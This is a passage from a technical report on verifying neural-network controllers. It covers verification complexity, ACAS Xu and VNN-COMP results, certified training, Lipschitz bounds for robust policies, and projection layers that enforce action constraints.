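All of these methods can take exponential time in the worst case, and there is a theoretical reason for this. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an SMT-based verifier of the same name, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a counterexample, meaning an input that violates a given property. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

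The first half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Given a proposed on-off pattern for the neurons, the network is linear, and solving a linear program quickly shows whether any input that produces this pattern is a counterexample.

Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is as hard as any in NP by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so a network with one such neuron per clause can count the failed clauses by adding the neurons' outputs.

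A network's inputs can also be fractions, which don't correspond to true or false. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so a second output that sums this expression over all the inputs is zero only when every input is 0 or 1. The verification question is then whether some set of inputs makes both outputs zero. A verifier that always answered this question quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

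The theorem covers the worst case, and a particular controller may be far easier to verify. Tools can often handle even deliberately difficult networks when they are small. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built 100 test networks from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools answered all 100 correctly. But if P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, the theorem rules out a complete verifier that finishes quickly on every network.

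### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system from the first section, has been the standard test case for twenty-odd verifiers over the past decade. Each of its 45 networks has 300 hidden neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories (a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict"), and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

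The properties describe how the engineers expected the system to behave. Property 3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when an approaching intruder is dead ahead (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). The competition uses ten properties, checking the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 checks.

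300 neurons can be on or off in about 2 × 10^90 combinations. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per check, and three tools settled all 186 checks within it, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of the checks.

A proof covers a continuous region of encounters, which no number of test flights could do. A refutation means that the network breaks the rule for at least one input in the region, though two real aircraft might never get into that position. Bak and Tran showed that a system can also pass many such checks and still steer into a collision, which matters more for safety.

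The ACAS Xu networks also show that verification works best when a controller has few inputs. These networks have five, so a verifier can cover a large part of what the controller will encounter and split that region into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose. A camera image has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of each even once would produce far too many pieces to check.

### The verification competition

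VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark (a set of related properties) gets a benchmark score of 100, and a tool's overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores.

In 2025 the competition ranked seven tools, on 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2) and PyRAT (1,228.4), according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that Huan Zhang's team at the University of Illinois,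 which leads the development of α,β-CROWN, had won four years in a row by 2024.

The team won again in July 2026, scoring 2,344 out of 2,400 points in a regular track that had grown to 24 benchmarks. The runner-up was Vibecheck, a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Writing a leading verifier used to take a research group years. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points and settled 3,108 properties, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong.

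On the benchmarks closest to control, α,β-CROWN now settles almost everything.

| Benchmark | What the network computes | Inputs | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories for aircraft | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering for a taxiing aircraft, from images that a second network generates | 4 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| cersyve | Safety conditions for a controller and plant model combined | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
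| LSNC-ReLU | Stability conditions for a simplified drone and its controller | 6 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| ml4acopf | Settings for a power grid and how far they break its limits | 22 to 402 | 63 of 69 | 68 of 69 |

α,β-CROWN also settled all 50 properties in a 2026 adaptive cruise control benchmark from the extended track. A property counts as settled whether it is proved or refuted, so a full score means that the verifier always reached an answer, not that the controllers were good. In cersyve, for example, half of the answers were counterexamples.

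These networks are small. The one in LSNC-ReLU has 275 parameters, and the drone in that benchmark moves in only two dimensions. Several benchmarks combine the network with a model of the system being controlled, so they go beyond the single decisions of ACAS Xu, but a separate competition covers full closed-loop analysis.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for VGG-16, each of which allows small changes to some or all of the pixel values in one photograph. OpenVLA, the robot model from the previous section, is about 50 times larger than VGG-16.

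A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, however. α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, multiply computed quantities together, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, but the scoring could not show whether they were right because no one produced a counterexample. On three traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of 45 properties, and no tool proved any.

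The size of the input set matters at least as much. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor object classifier gives the same label when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot's camera moves from vibration alone.

The overall shares therefore do not show how often verification would succeed on a controller from industry. Tool developers and other researchers propose the benchmarks and choose the time limits. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track and, for some of them, removed the properties that a basic version of CROWN could prove. This filtering makes a benchmark harder, while the small networks and small input sets make it easier. The results are better evidence of progress than of success rates in industry.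 On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, with the same two networks and time limit, α,β-CROWN rose from 64.5 percent in 2025 to 80 percent in 2026.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

The methods so far analyze a network after it has been trained, whereas certified training changes the training itself. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each training example. Certified training instead computes bounds on the network's output over a small box of inputs around each example, and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. The bounds are formulas in the weights, so the usual gradient methods still work. The resulting network behaves well across each box, and its bounds are tight enough to show this.

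Certified training, which trains a network so that tight bounds on its outputs can be proved, usually uses interval arithmetic because it is fast and training has to compute the bounds millions of times. Interval bounds are loose, and the weights that tighten them are not the ones that fit the data best, so the network loses some accuracy. Many recent methods reduce this loss of accuracy by training on a mix of the interval bound and the error on inputs found by an adversarial attack.

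Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained in this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted pixel change would alter the answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network reached 83.5 percent ordinary accuracy and 66.0 percent certified accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. With 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Networks trained in the ordinary way classify well over 95 percent of these photographs correctly.

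A guarantee against barely visible changes therefore lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and a guarantee four times as wide lowers it by about forty. A steering network that misread the road that often would be useless, even with a proof that it was stable under small changes.

Even these networks, which Kaulen trained to be easy to verify, can take a long time to check. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. For a wider CIFAR-10 network, it failed to settle 14.3 percent. That network had higher ordinary accuracy than its narrower counterpart but lower certified accuracy, at 60.3 percent. Some of the gap may come from true properties that the verifier ran out of time to prove.

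All of this evidence comes from image classification. Certified training can work much better for networks with only a few inputs, as it did for the LSNC-ReLU drone controller. Its training process included branch and bound, which concentrated training on the regions where the proof still failed.

### What interval bounds can and cannot do

The accuracy cost raises the question of whether interval arithmetic is simply too crude, or whether training has not yet found the right networks. The small plant shows that the choice of network matters. The formula

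u = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − 1.5x))

gives exactly the same action as the two-neuron policy for every x. But now interval arithmetic works perfectly. For x between −2 and 2, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 4, the outer one between 0 and 2, and u between −1 and 1, which is the true range. In the original version, two neurons side by side partly cancel, and interval arithmetic cannot account for the cancellation. Here the neurons form a chain, so there is nothing to cancel.

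*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ above zero, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box of inputs in the region, interval arithmetic on the network gives the function's minimum and maximum over that box to within δ. In principle, therefore, interval arithmetic does not exclude any continuous control policy. However, the theorem only establishes that the network exists. The construction needs more neurons as δ shrinks, and nothing in it suggests that gradient-based training would find such a network.

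A year later, the same three researchers, Mirman, Baader and Vechev, proved a result in the opposite direction. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that for any network that classifies three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. It also shows that for any radius smaller than 1, there is a set of points, each at least 2 away from the others, that no network with one hidden layer can classify in a way that lets interval arithmetic prove the answer constant within that radius of every point. The number of points needed grows at most in proportion to one over the radius. A correct classifier does exist, because the regions around the points do not touch.

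The two theorems are compatible because the positive result builds a network for a given function and tolerance, while the negative result starts with a given network, for which a specification can be chosen that leaves no room for the slack in its interval bounds. The chain above works because u never increases as x increases. A single chain of neurons cannot rise and then fall, so a policy that does so needs at least two paths through the network, which brings back the cancellation problem.

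The safety margin therefore matters for a controller. If the true output range is −0.9 to 0.9 and the limit is 1, interval bounds can prove that a suitable network stays within the limit. If the policy has to use its full permitted action, as it does for the small plant at x = 2, there may be no margin, and the engineer needs either a network whose structure happens to suit interval bounds, like the chain, or a verifier that splits.

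## What does a Lipschitz bound guarantee?

A network whose output provably stays within a range can still jump from one end of the range to the other when its input barely changes. A Lipschitz bound limits such jumps. A function f has a Lipschitz bound L if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The smallest L for which this is true is the Lipschitz constant.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. A Lipschitz constant means little without its norms and units. If an engineer switches a sensor from metres to centimetres and rescales the network to match, the constant falls by a factor of 100, but the controller behaves as before.

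### Multiplying the layers

The simplest way to bound a network's constant is to treat each layer separately. In the difference between two outputs of a layer, the biases cancel. The weight matrix W stretches the difference between the inputs by at most its spectral norm, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. ReLU never widens a difference, because its slope is 0 or 1. If one layer stretches differences by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a whole network,

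L ≤ ‖W(1)‖ × ‖W(2)‖ × … × ‖W(n)‖.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) gives this product bound and notes that it need not be tight. For example, the two-neuron policy, u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1), has first-layer weights 1.5 and 1.5, with spectral norm 1.5√2, and second-layer weights −1 and 1, with spectral norm √2. The product of the norms is 3, twice the true Lipschitz constant of 1.5.

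A change in x moves the inputs of both hidden neurons by the same amount, but the output depends only on the difference between the neurons. The product bound is too large here because it is calculated as if the first layer stretched its input in exactly the direction to which the second layer is most sensitive. If each of 20 layers added an excess factor of 2, the bound would be about a million times too large. The chain version of the same policy, u = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − 1.5x)), has layer norms of 1.5, 1 and 1, and its product bound is exact.

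Inaccurate constants for the activation functions can loosen the bound further. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, has a constant of 1/4, while some earlier work used 1. That error multiplies the bound by four for each sigmoid layer.

LipSDP, a method that Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, gets a tighter bound by analysing all the neurons together. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δs and Δr be the resulting changes in a neuron's input and output. ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, so Δr lies between 0 and Δs, and the product Δr(Δs − Δr) is never negative. In the two-neuron policy, Δs = 1.5Δx for both neurons and Δu = Δr₂ − Δr₁. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

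1.5²Δx² − Δu² = (1.5Δx − Δr₁ − Δr₂)² + 2Δr₁(1.5Δx − Δr₁) + 2Δr₂(1.5Δx − Δr₂).

No term on the right can be negative, so |Δu| is at most 1.5|Δx|. This proves the exact constant. LipSDP automates the search for multipliers (here both are 2) that prove the smallest possible bound. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle, but its matrix has a row for every hidden neuron, so it needs a great deal of computation for large networks.

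Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. To see how loose a proved bound is, *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) searches for two nearby inputs with very different outputs. Any such pair gives a lower limit on the constant, which lies between this limit and the proved bound.

### Penalties and built-in bounds

Engineers can also control the Lipschitz constant during training. A gradient penalty raises the training loss when the output changes too quickly around a sampled input. This often produces a smooth policy, but the output can still change quickly where the extra reward outweighs the penalty, and nothing limits the network between samples. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) point out in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that such penalties do not provably enforce a bound. If the structure of the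 network limits the weights, however, the bound holds for every input and for any training data.

Spectral normalisation is the most common structure of this kind. It divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm so that no layer increases the distance between two inputs, and a fixed factor then sets the bound for the whole network. But it controls only the direction that each matrix stretches most. The other directions can shrink at every layer, so the network may be far less sensitive than the bound allows.

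An orthogonal layer avoids this loss by preserving all lengths. One way to build it is the Cayley transform, which takes any square matrix P, computes A = P − Pᵀ, and uses the weights

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix and Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. The result is orthogonal for every P, so ordinary training can adjust P freely.

ReLU still loses part of the signal, because it sets negative inputs to zero. Anil and colleagues proved that if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activation is ReLU, tanh or similar, a network whose slope has size 1 almost everywhere must be linear. Such networks therefore cannot represent even the absolute value |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. For example, suppose the first layer has the weights 1/√2 and −1/√2. At x = 3 the neurons' inputs are 2.12 and −2.12, and at x = −3 the two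 are swapped. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, and a second layer with weights of 1/√2 turns the other into 1.5, half the correct value.

Anil and colleagues proposed an activation called GroupSort, which instead sorts the neurons' values in small groups. Sorting turns both pairs into (2.12, −2.12), and a second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then gives 3 for both. They proved that, on a closed and bounded set of inputs, networks that sort in pairs can approximate any real-valued function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired without exceeding that constant themselves.

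The proof uses two facts. First, for any two inputs and any two outputs that are no farther apart than the inputs, some network in the family maps those inputs to those outputs. Second, running two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives another network in the family, which always returns the larger (or the smaller) output. By a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a family with both properties can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired.

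The side-by-side step requires a limit on each matrix's largest row sum of absolute values, because stacking two matrices does not increase that sum. Stacking can increase the spectral norm, and Anil and colleagues left open the case where that norm is limited instead. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a related result for residual networks, in which each layer adds what it computes to its input.

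For a controller with one action, the theorem means that a Lipschitz bound need not rule out any policy that satisfies the bound. The theorem does not show that training will find the right network, but sorting helped a great deal in experiments. On a test function with 512 inputs, where a perfect fit scores 1, ReLU networks with seven layers scored 0.49, networks that sort in pairs scored 0.88, and networks that sort a whole layer at once scored 1.00.

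The sandwich layer, a later design by Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester, parameterizes its weights so that they always satisfy the LipSDP condition. It consists of a matrix, an activation and a second matrix, and only the combination has to meet the bound. The matrices themselves can have spectral norms above 1, which gives training more freedom than an orthogonal layer does.

### What the bound proves for the small plant

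Suppose a sensor measures the state of the small plant with an error of at most 0.1. The two-neuron policy has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, so the error changes its action, and therefore the next state, by at most 0.15. Without the error, the policy moves every state between −1.7 and 1.7 to within 1.55 of zero. With the error, the next state is still within 1.7 of zero, so the state stays in that range forever.

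The proof combines the Lipschitz bound with the plant model and the policy's behaviour when the sensor is accurate. It is conservative. The policy keeps every state that starts between −2 and 2 in that range despite the sensor error, because near the edges it applies its full action, which small errors do not change. A local Lipschitz constant computed near the edges would be zero and would show this.

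Without the other two ingredients, a Lipschitz bound guarantees little about safety. For example, the policy u = 0 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the lowest possible, but it lets the state grow until it leaves the range.

Stability also sets a minimum for the constant. If a policy outputs zero at x = 0 and has a constant of L, its action is at most L|x| in size, so

|x(k+1)| ≥ 1.5|x(k)| − L|x(k)| = (1.5 − L)|x(k)|.

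With L at or below 0.5, the state can never get closer to zero. Changing the policy's output at zero does not solve the problem, because two states a distance D apart are at least (1.5 − L)D apart one step later. If L is below 0.5, the gap keeps growing, so at most one starting state can remain between −2 and 2 forever. Lowering L to reduce the effect of sensor noise eventually makes the plant impossible to control.

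### Images and test grids

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the values run from 0 to 1 and each one changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, the Euclidean norm of the change is

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52.

A policy with a Lipschitz constant of 1 may change its action by 1.52, about three quarters of the full range from −1 to 1, in response to an input difference that nobody would notice.

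Keeping the change in action below 0.1 would require a Lipschitz constant of about 0.066, which would also limit the policy's response to real objects. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 5 by 10 pixels and changes each of the 150 color values there by 0.2. The image changes by √150 × 0.2 ≈ 2.4 in Euclidean norm, so the policy can change its action by at most 0.16. The norm adds up tiny changes over the whole image, so the norm of the invisible noise is more than half that of the change the pedestrian makes.

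The maximum norm separates the noise from the pedestrian much better, at 1/255 for the noise and 0.2 for the pedestrian. But a Euclidean bound of L guarantees only a bound of 388L for input changes measured in the maximum norm, where 388 is the square root of the number of input values. Designers who want a useful bound in the maximum norm have to constrain the network in that norm from the start.

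A Lipschitz bound can also extend test results to untested inputs. If a test shows that the output is inside its limit by a margin m, the output also stays within the limit for every input closer than m/L. In the maximum norm, each test covers a cube with sides of length 2m/L, so covering a unit cube with d inputs takes about

(L/2m)^d tests.

With L = 1.5 and m = 0.1, the method requires about 8 tests for one input and about 24,000 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. For 49 inputs it requires about 10^43 tests, and for the colour image the number of tests has more than 130,000 digits. The method is practical only for functions of a few variables, such as small learned Lyapunov functions.

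### Simulated policies

Barbara and colleagues tested whether built-in Lipschitz bounds make reinforcement learning policies more robust. Their first task was to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions, so small measurement errors can have large effects. An unconstrained network scored −153, and a sandwich network with a bound of 4 scored −157, where higher is better. When they added a delay of 0.1 seconds or made small adversarial changes to the measurements, the bounded policy could still balance the pendulum but the unconstrained one could not. A bound of 3 was too tight and hurt performance even without interference.

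The second task was the video game Pong, which the networks played from images. The best possible score is 21 and the worst is −21. These are the results for a bound of 10, averaged over four networks of each design. The attack size is the Euclidean norm of the smallest adversarial change to the image that made the policy lose.

| Network | Proved bound | Highest sensitivity found | Score without attack | Attack size needed to beat it |
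|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | not tested |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | more than 200 |

All three constrained designs had the same guarantee, but the networks with spectral normalisation were much less sensitive than the bound allowed, and their policies lost almost every point. With a bound of 100, they scored 14.8, but an attack of size 21.3 was enough to beat them, which is only slightly larger than the attack that beat the unconstrained network.

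In Pong, the guarantee limits how much the network's scores for the possible paddle moves can change, but the chosen move may still change. If each score can change by at most 0.1, the highest-scoring move stays highest if it leads by more than 0.2, but a smaller lead may not be enough. The attack sizes were measured with one method of attack, and a better method might succeed with a smaller change to the input.

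In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied a Lipschitz bound to imitation learning. For each task, they recorded 100 runs of an expert policy and trained networks to copy it, adding a penalty whenever the product of the layer norms exceeded a target. Unlike a gradient penalty, this penalty acts on the proved bound itself, so the product of the norms after training is a valid bound even if it misses the target. They then disturbed the policies' measurements by up to 0.03 in the three robot tasks and 0.1 in CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart.

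| Task | Target bound | Reward without attack: ordinary / bounded | Reward under the worst attack: ordinary / bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 / 3,330 | 889 / 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 4,378 / 4,370 | 1,394 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 / 5,313 | 2,348 / 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 / 473 | 186 / 207 |

The bounded policies lost about 2 percent or less of their normal reward and did better under attack on every task. They were still far from safe. The bounded Hopper policy lost two thirds of its reward under the worst attack.

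Wu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much total reward an attack can cost. For policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities, as in CartPole, the limit is

R L ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward per step, L is the policy's constant, ε is the attack size, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With R = 1, L = 10, ε = 0.1 and a typical γ of 0.99, the formula allows a loss of 10,000, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. For the robot tasks, the theory assumes that the probabilities of the next state change gradually with the state and action. A simulator without random dynamics violates this assumption, because even a slight change in the action makes a different next state certain. The gains in the table are therefore experimental results, not guaranteed ones.

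*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar limit and proves that pruning, which sets some weights to zero, never raises it. In their simulated robot tasks, moderate pruning improved robustness by up to 25 percent while the policies kept at least 95 percent of their normal performance.

However, the proof does not fully support the title, because a network's true sensitivity can rise when its bound falls. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41. Pruning the −1 to 0 raises the norm to 1.62, while the estimate that Pedley and colleagues use falls from 2 to 1.73. Pruning every weight would lower the bound to zero, but the policy would then give the same output for every input.

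### Humanoid robots

Simulated motors can often change their torque instantly, and a policy that learns to rely on this may make a real robot shake. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot. The policy took 49 inputs and set the torques of 12 leg joints 250 times a second. Without a limit on the policy's sensitivity, the real robot vibrated and failed to walk. With either a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation, it walked without visible vibration in tests of five seconds each.

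Spectral normalisation used 12.1 gigabytes of graphics memory in training, compared with 19.0 for the gradient penalty, but it made the robot follow speed commands less accurately. Performance also depended on the bound, with a factor of 0.2 on the last layer working best. A factor of 1.0 allowed jittery motion, and the policy failed to learn with 0.1.

Even normalising the policy does not by itself give a strict guarantee. Shin and colleagues estimate the spectral norms by power iteration, a fast method whose estimates approach the true value from below. Dividing a matrix by a slightly low estimate leaves its norm slightly above 1. An engineer can get a valid bound after training by computing the norms accurately and multiplying them together.

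In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) train a policy to make a Unitree G1 humanoid yield when pushed. The policy sets target positions for the joints, and a conventional controller pulls the joints toward them. If the policy's Lipschitz constant were zero, the targets would stay fixed and the controller would resist any push with its full stiffness. He and Nakamura therefore penalise the combined stiffness of the policy and the controller. When a falling 2.5-kilogram weight jerked the real robot's hand, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds without the penalty.

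Another version was trained with a single limit on the policy's sensitivity. It worked with a limit of 2.0, but lower limits made the robot unstable, much as a Lipschitz constant below 0.5 makes the small plant unstable. Both versions use soft penalties during training, so neither has a proved bound.

### Transformers

Vision-language-action models are usually transformers, which represent their input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image. Their central operation, dot-product attention, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. In the simplest case, where each token is a single number, the weight of x_j in the average that replaces x_i is proportional to exp(a x_i x_j), where a is a learned number.

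Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant. When x_i is zero, all N tokens get equal weight, and the output for x_i changes at the rate

a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/N.

The variance is unbounded, so the rate is too. For example, with a = 1 and the tokens 0, 100 and −100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.001 changes its output from 0 to about 6.7.

Pixel values are bounded, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. However, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that known bounds grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. Kim and colleagues designed an alternative form of attention that bases the weights on the distance between tokens. Its bound holds for all inputs, but still grows somewhat faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

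In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that satisfied a Lipschitz bound throughout training. They limited the weight matrices, rescaled the attention, and changed how each block combines its result with its input. A standard transformer adds the two, which can double the Lipschitz constant at every block. They used a weighted average instead, which keeps the constant at 1 if the block's own constant is 1.

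The experiments used language models with 145 million parameters that predicted the next token of internet text. The size of a change was the largest root-mean-square change in any token.

| Model | Proved bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Loosely constrained | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
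| Loosely constrained, more training | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A Lipschitz bound of 10^264 rules out nothing in practice. Even if the input changes by only 10^−45, which is about the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store, the bound allows the output to change by 10^219.

The true Lipschitz constant of the model with the 10^264 bound is probably far lower. In a sample of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. Small networks had much lower bounds. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60 percent accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Two simple image classifiers both had about 45 percent accuracy, but because they were trained differently, one had a bound of 15.2 and the other had a bound of 7,618.8.

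Newhouse and colleagues computed their bounds layer by layer and left tighter methods to future work. The basic form of LipSDP would not be enough, because it relies on each neuron's activation having a limited slope, and attention multiplies together quantities that both vary with the input.

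## Can a network be built so that it cannot output a forbidden action?

A designer can rule out particular actions, which a Lipschitz bound cannot do, by ending the network with a layer that replaces every forbidden output with a permitted one. The tanh layer from the first section does this when the permitted range is fixed. A projection layer, which moves a forbidden output to the nearest permitted action, also works when the permitted set changes with the input.

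As with tanh, the constraint holds for any weights, even before training. Other methods train until a proof succeeds. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train controllers on a loss built from interval bounds, and their guarantee holds only once that loss reaches exactly zero.

### Projection onto a half-space

The simplest constraint on a list of actions u is one linear inequality, a·u ≤ b. The permitted actions then form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The shortest way back to the boundary runs along the direction a, so the nearest permitted action is

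P(u) = u − a · ReLU(a·u − b) / ‖a‖².

The ReLU is zero when u already satisfies the constraint. Suppose two motors share a power supply, so u₁ + u₂ cannot exceed 1. Then a = (1, 1), b = 1 and ‖a‖² = 2. The proposal (1, 0.6) exceeds the limit by 0.6, so the layer subtracts 0.3 from each action and outputs (0.7, 0.3). *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) uses this formula as the building block for controllers with several safety constraints.

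Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extended the formula to several inequalities at once. If each row of a matrix A is one constraint, with lower limits l and upper limits h, their layer computes

P(u) = u + A⁺ [ReLU(l − Au) − ReLU(Au − h)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

A, l and h may all depend on the network's input. For each violated constraint, the formula sets the corresponding entry of Au to the limit it violates, and it leaves the other entries unchanged. The output is not always the nearest permitted action. If the first motor also has a limit of u₁ ≤ 1, the proposal (1, 0.6) satisfies that limit, so the formula keeps u₁ at 1 and outputs (1, 0), although (0.7, 0.3) is closer.

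The formula also requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than actions. With two motors, a separate limit on each takes up both rows. The shared limit would add a third, so the designer would need a numerical solver.

### Quadratic programs as layers

*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) showed how to put a quadratic program solver inside a network. A quadratic program minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Projecting a point u onto the set where Az ≤ b is one example, because it finds the z in that set that minimises ½‖z − u‖².

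Training needs to know how the solution z changes when the proposal u changes. Amos and Kolter get this from the equations that any solution must satisfy, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. For projection, they include

z = u − Aᵀλ,

where λ has one nonnegative entry per constraint, which is zero unless z lies on that constraint's boundary. A small change in u usually leaves z on the same boundaries, so differentiating the conditions gives a set of linear equations for the change in z. In the motor example, raising the first proposal from 1 to 1.1 moves the output from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.75, 0.25).

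Min and Azizan use this kind of solver for any convex permitted set. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

### Training through the layer

Projection removes part of the training signal. If the network raises both proposals by 0.1, from (1, 0.6) to (1.1, 0.7), the output is still (0.7, 0.3), so the gradient in that direction is zero. A controller that outputs a single number loses its whole gradient whenever it proposes a forbidden action, as it does with clipping.

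Min and Azizan demonstrated the problem with a small network whose second output could not exceed 0.9. The target for one training example was (−0.5, 0.5), but before training, the network's proposed second output was above the limit. With small training steps, the final output stayed stuck at 0.9 because small changes to a forbidden proposal did not affect it. Adding a second training example or taking larger steps fixed this. They expect such stalls to be rare when training averages over many examples. They also suggest training without the layer at first, with a penalty for violations.

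In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to copy an expert. They added a small term to the loss that compares the network's output before projection with the expert's action, so some gradient remains even when changing that output does not change the projected one.

Another way to keep the gradient is to map the network's output directly into the permitted set, as Konstantinov and Utkin (2023) do in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*. For a single action, a tanh layer whose limits depend on the input can do this. For several actions, their method must start from a point inside the permitted set, and finding a new one for every input is difficult.

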